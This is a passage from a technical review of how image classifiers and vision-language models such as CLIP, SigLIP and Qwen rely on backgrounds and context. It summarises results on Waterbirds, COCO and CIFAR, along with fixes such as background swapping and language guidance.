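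Both tests can only examine cues that someone has thought to change. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that the usual evaluations check whether a model avoids specific known shortcuts, but not whether it uses features relevant to the task. High worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds shows that a network can cope with misleading land and water scenes, but not whether it would be misled by a watermark that never appears in the test images.

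## Tests on vision-language models

Unlike most of the networks described so far, CLIP can classify images without training on labelled examples of the classes, which is called *zero-shot* classification. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on captioned images so that an image and its caption produce similar vectors. To classify birds, a researcher writes one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and the logit for each class is the scaled dot product of the image's vector and the sentence's vector. Multimodal language models, such as GPT-4o-mini, answer questions about images. In the usual design, a vision encoder turns patches of the image into vectors, and a language model takes these vectors and the question as input and generates a text answer.

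Waterbirds results need a different interpretation for zero-shot vision-language models, because these models never saw the training images and so cannot have learned from them the correlation that Sagawa and colleagues introduced. If such a model does worse on mismatched backgrounds, it may have learned from other photographs that gulls tend to appear by the sea. It may also match the word "waterbird" to the wrong birds or handle the pasted images poorly. The mislabelled species also matter more, because a zero-shot model that correctly classifies a meadowlark as a landbird is marked wrong.

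### The same features with and without training

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) compares zero-shot classification with linear heads trained on the same frozen features. It tests CLIP and SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind. The table gives percent accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Classifier | CLIP, average | CLIP, worst group | SigLIP 2, average | SigLIP 2, worst group |
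|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 74.5 | 51.3 | 72.4 | 50.9 |
| Head trained with 95% matching backgrounds | 79.8 | 61.6 | 83.6 | 67.4 |
| Head trained with 100% matching backgrounds | 62.4 | 24.5 | 63.2 | 21.9 |

The worst-group accuracy of 24.5% is mostly due to the training set, since the same features gave 51.3% without it. Refitting the last layer on balanced groups gave 91.3% for CLIP and 92.2% for SigLIP 2, so these encoders can produce good features for recognising the birds.

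Zaazou and Thomas suggest that the encoders represent a scene roughly as an object vector plus a background vector. They pasted objects onto backgrounds and measured the cosine between the combined image's vector and the sum of the object's and background's vectors. The average was 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP, and 0.72 for an ImageNet classifier. These scores are hard to compare because the vectors of natural images point in similar directions, even when the images are unrelated. If the vectors of any two images had a cosine of 0.7, the cosine between one image's vector and the sum of two unrelated images' vectors would be 0.76.

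To remedy this, Zaazou and Thomas paste each bird onto many random backgrounds and average the resulting vectors, which leaves the bird's part plus a nearly constant background part. They then train the encoder to produce this average regardless of the background. With a head trained on perfectly matched images, this raised worst-group accuracy to 91.8% for CLIP and 92.7% for SigLIP 2. Ordinary training on the same pasted images gave 71.4% and 76.8%, so exposure to random backgrounds explains much but not all of the gain. The method also improved worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points on real photographs of animals in usual and unusual surroundings.

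The zero-shot results improved less evenly. SigLIP 2's average accuracy rose from 72.4% to 88.7%, but its worst-group accuracy rose only from 50.9% to 59.1%, so background may not be the main problem for that group.

### How much depends on the class names

The wording of the classes can matter more than the background. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tried two sets of sentences on Waterbirds. One used only the words "waterbird" and "landbird". For the other, which named all 200 species, they combined the species' logits into two class scores. The table gives error rates in percent when each model answers only the roughly 80% of images on which its two class scores differ most.

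| Model | All groups, two class names | All groups, species names | Worst group, two class names | Worst group, species names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI) | 26.0 | 9.8 | 58.9 | 28.1 |
| CLIP (LAION data) | 36.2 | 7.3 | 76.7 | 25.7 |
| SigLIP | 12.2 | 1.5 | 52.3 | 5.3 |

For SigLIP, naming the species removed about 90% of the worst group's errors. Perhaps the model recognizes albatrosses and grebes better than the category "waterbird". The word also contains "water", so a picture of a lake may match a prompt that uses it, whatever bird is in the picture.

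Background still had an effect with species names. Sahoo and colleagues pasted each test bird onto new scenes, keeping its position and size. Switching between land and water changed the difference between the class scores more than switching to another scene of the same type did. The change was 1.67 times as large for OpenAI's CLIP, 1.56 times for the LAION version and 1.39 times for SigLIP. Replacing one lake with another therefore had 60% to 72% of the effect of replacing a lake with a forest. Without the same-type comparison, all of that effect would have looked like reliance on land and water. They caution that pasting artefacts and differences between scenes limit what the test can prove about causes.

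Even among images that the models classified correctly, an image with a matching background had a larger score difference than one with a mismatched background 67% to 72% of the time. A system that declines to answer when the difference is small would therefore decline more often for birds in unusual places.

### Asking multimodal models about Waterbirds

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) avoided some of the trouble with the word "waterbird" by listing birds it covers, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, before asking whether the image contained one. The table gives the accuracy for each group in percent. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how many percentage points more often the model answered "yes" with water backgrounds than with land backgrounds, averaged over the two kinds of bird. The Qwen row probably refers to Qwen2-VL.

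| Model | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Landbirds on land | Extra "yes" answers on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 94.6 | 81.4 | 64.0 | 96.0 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3.2 | 94.3 | 79.9 | 39.0 | 70.9 | 23.2 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 59.3 | 13.2 | 77.4 | 99.8 | 34.2 |

Worst-group accuracy depends on both the effect of the background and how often a model answers "yes" overall. The background affects Qwen and Llama almost equally, but worst-group accuracy is 64.0% for Qwen and 39.0% for Llama because Llama answers "yes" more often, even for 29% of landbirds on land. LLaVA answers "yes" less often, which lowers its accuracy for waterbirds on land to 13.2%.

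Hosseini and colleagues interpret the gaps as a clear sign of spurious correlations, but they warn that the models may also fail because the pasted images look unnatural. They prefer to use real photographs to judge how these models behave in practice.

### Searching ordinary photographs for cues

For real photographs, Hosseini and colleagues automated the search for cues:

1. GPT-4 suggests 32 things that often appear with an object, such as a road with a fire hydrant. Further questions to GPT-4 filter out parts of the object and things that are hard to detect.
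2. An object detector scores every photograph for each remaining cue.
3. The model under test answers three versions of "Is there a fire hydrant in the image?" for the 50 or 100 photographs with the highest scores, and for as many with the lowest.
4. The difference in accuracy between the two sets is the cue's gap. The procedure keeps the cue with the largest gap.

They repeat this on photographs without the object, where "yes" is a false alarm. The table shows percentages averaged over the object classes of COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes.

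| Model | Accuracy with cue | Accuracy without cue | False alarms with cue | False alarms without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 95.6 | 79.6 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

Choosing the cue with the largest gap exaggerates that gap. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time regardless of the cue, and ten unrelated cues pass the filters. With 100 photographs in each set, the largest of the ten gaps would average about six points by chance. Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and found evidence of a real signal, but some of Qwen3.5's 10.5-point gap could be due to chance. Remeasuring the chosen cue's gap on new photographs would remove this bias.

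The two sets also contain different photographs. A hydrant in a warehouse may be harder to recognise because it is smaller or half hidden, rather than because the road is missing. The false alarms are better evidence that context misleads the models, because those photographs contain no hydrant whose size or visibility could explain the error.

Warning the models about misleading cues hardly helped. On HardImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs of objects with strong cues, Qwen2-VL's gap was 6.2 points with the plain question, 8.2 when the prompt warned against misleading backgrounds, and 8.1 when it named the strongest cue. Llama's gap shrank slightly, from 10.4 points to 8.6 with the warning and 9.6 with the cue named. Linear classifiers fitted directly to a vision encoder's features had an average gap of about six points, similar to Qwen2-VL's. Some of the dependence on context therefore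 arises before the language model processes the image features, which may be why instructions do so little.

### Swapping backgrounds automatically

An instruction to ignore the background did help in a test by Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*. They asked Qwen3-VL-Thinking, which reasons in text before answering, whether each Waterbirds image showed a landbird or a waterbird. With the instruction, its average accuracy was 86.5% and its worst-group accuracy was 70.6%. They say that its performance dropped significantly without the instruction but give no figure. They also don't report accuracy for all four groups, so the errors could come from the background, the class names or both.

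In the same comparison, zero-shot CLIP had a worst-group accuracy of only 31.5%. Its average accuracy was 60.0%, below the 77.8% it would get by always answering "landbird". On one version of Spawrious, where the classes are four dog breeds, the same model had a worst-group accuracy of 90.3%, compared with 72.5% for the best trained method. Roder and Schweighofer attribute this result to the many dog pictures in CLIP's training data and to weaker links between breed and background. The difference also fits the finding that CLIP does much better with species names than with "waterbird" and "landbird".

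The paper's own method, AutoBackSwap, trains an ordinary classifier on images in which birds have been moved to new backgrounds. A person first marked which squares of a 16 by 16 grid contained the bird in 287 training images, which took just over four hours. A small network learns from these marks to find the bird in the other images. An image generator fills the hole left by each bird, and the method then pastes the birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds, varying their size, position and angle. The table gives accuracy in percent for ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s. "Matched only" means that the training set contained no birds on the wrong background, and the averages are not weighted by training group size.

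| Training | All groups, average | All groups, worst | Matched only, average | Matched only, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6 | 74.9 | 68.4 | 33.4 |
| Group DRO | 94.8 | 82.2 | 65.3 | 27.6 |
| DFR | 94.3 | 90.7 | 60.1 | 15.1 |
| AutoBackSwap | 95.0 | 93.0 | 95.1 | 92.2 |

When Pal and colleagues removed the mismatched images, standard training with a pretrained network reached only 33.4%, so pretraining alone evidently doesn't solve the problem. AutoBackSwap succeeds because it uses the 287 marked images to learn which part of the picture defines the class, which it could not learn from the matched images alone.

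Filling the bird's area with the average colour of the remaining background, instead of using the image generator, lowered worst-group accuracy by only about two points. Marking too little of the bird lowered accuracy much more, presumably because parts of the bird remained in the background.

### Coarse patterns and fine detail in CLIP

*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* measures how simple CLIP's responses are, whereas the preceding experiments concern features people can name. Earlier measures of simplicity gradually blend one image into another and add up how much a logit changes along the way. The paper rejects this approach because the total doesn't separate the complexity of a response from its size. A logit that climbs steadily from 0 to 4 has a total change of 4, and so does one that goes from 0 to 1 and back twice, although the second response is more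 complex.

The alternative splits images into spatial frequencies. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as a bright sky above a dark forest, and high frequencies carry fine detail. The method blends only one band of frequencies from one image into another, then divides the total change in the logit by the size of the difference between the images in that band to get the sensitivity to that band. It measures simplicity bias as the ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency sensitivity.

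The researchers varied the bias by smoothing the activation functions in CLIP's ResNets and rescaling internal values in its vision transformer, ViT-B/16. They then fine-tuned the models on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10.1 and 10.2 are newer test sets with the same classes. The last column gives accuracy under PGD, an attack that follows the network's gradient in small steps.

| Model | Setting | Low/high ratio | CIFAR-10.1 (%) | CIFAR-10.2 (%) | Under attack (%) |
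|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Original | 1.59 | 90.2 | 86.0 | 41.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Smoother | 2.39 | 92.3 | 87.2 | 26.6 |
| ResNet-101 | Original | 0.57 | 91.6 | 86.9 | 33.9 |
| ResNet-101 | Smoother | 0.85 | 92.3 | 88.7 | 22.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | Original | 3.18 | 93.9 | 89.1 | 21.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | Smaller scale | 3.31 | 94.7 | 89.3 | 17.3 |

The older measure stayed at 0.31 for ResNet-50 in both settings. The new ratio rose mainly because sensitivity to fine detail fell from 2.06 to 1.36, while sensitivity to low frequencies barely changed.

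A stronger bias was associated with slightly better accuracy on the newer test sets and clearly worse resistance to the attack. However, the benefit depends on the task. On iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, mild smoothing raised ResNet-50's average per-class F1 score from 42.5 to 46.2 on familiar data but lowered it from 27.4 to 27.0 under distribution shift. ResNet-101's score rose in both cases.

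The loss of robustness may occur because smoother networks rely on fewer patterns, as in the experiments of Shah and colleagues, or because their gradients are more useful to an attacker. Pixle, an attack that rearranges pixels without using gradients, gave less consistent results. ResNet-50 resisted it slightly better with mild smoothing but much worse with strong smoothing, and the transformer resisted it best at its original setting.

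The ratio also can't show whether a model relies on a shortcut. The colour of a lake and the outline of a large bird are both mostly low-frequency, so a model could have a high ratio while relying on either one.

### Language as a training signal

Since CLIP learns from captions, language might also help an ordinary classifier learn the right feature. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* tested this in two ways. Explicit guidance trains the network so that similarities between image features match those between a language model's vectors for the class descriptions. Implicit guidance passes the image features through a frozen block of a language model before the final classification. The table gives Waterbirds accuracy in percent.

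| Training | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Landbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 77.0 | 12.5 | 40.8 | 95.3 |
| Explicit | 83.5 | 18.2 | 47.6 | 96.9 |
| Implicit | 86.8 | 20.2 | 46.1 | 96.7 |

The networks became better at recognising birds but remained almost as dependent on the background. Accuracy on waterbirds improved by up to eight points on land backgrounds and by more on water backgrounds, so the gap between the two grew slightly, from 64 points to 65 and 67. For landbirds, the gap shrank from 55 points to 49 and 51.

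Explicit guidance can add little in this task because two classes have only two descriptions, so the language model adds only one number to the labels, the similarity between those descriptions. The implicit version also used a variant of Adam, while the other networks used SGD, and Vasudeva and colleagues found that Adam alone can reduce reliance on a simple feature. The gains were larger on a version of CelebA in which gender was correlated with hair colour. Accuracy on women who weren't blonde, a group missing from training, rose from 27.7% to 47.7% with explicit guidance and 53.8% with implicit guidance.

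### Which models researchers have tested

The most recent multimodal models in these background and context tests are Qwen3-VL-Thinking, tested on Waterbirds and Spawrious, and Qwen3.5-9B, tested on ordinary photographs. The only OpenAI chat model in these tests is GPT-4o-mini. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) includes GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and uses photographs from CUB, the source of the birds in Waterbirds. But it tests whether models can identify the species, which they could do well while still relying on the background.

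*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that evaluations often report one overall error rate, without separating answers based on the object from answers based on its surroundings. Most methods for finding spurious cues also need a defined classification task, but people use multimodal models for open-ended questions. *SPELUNKA* (2026) aims to find unexpected associations without such a task.

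No published background test appears to cover the leading models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released in late 2026. GPT-4o-mini's 20-point gap doesn't show how large the gap would be for those models. Neither does Qwen3.5's smaller gap, since Hosseini and colleagues warn against using their figures to compare models directly.
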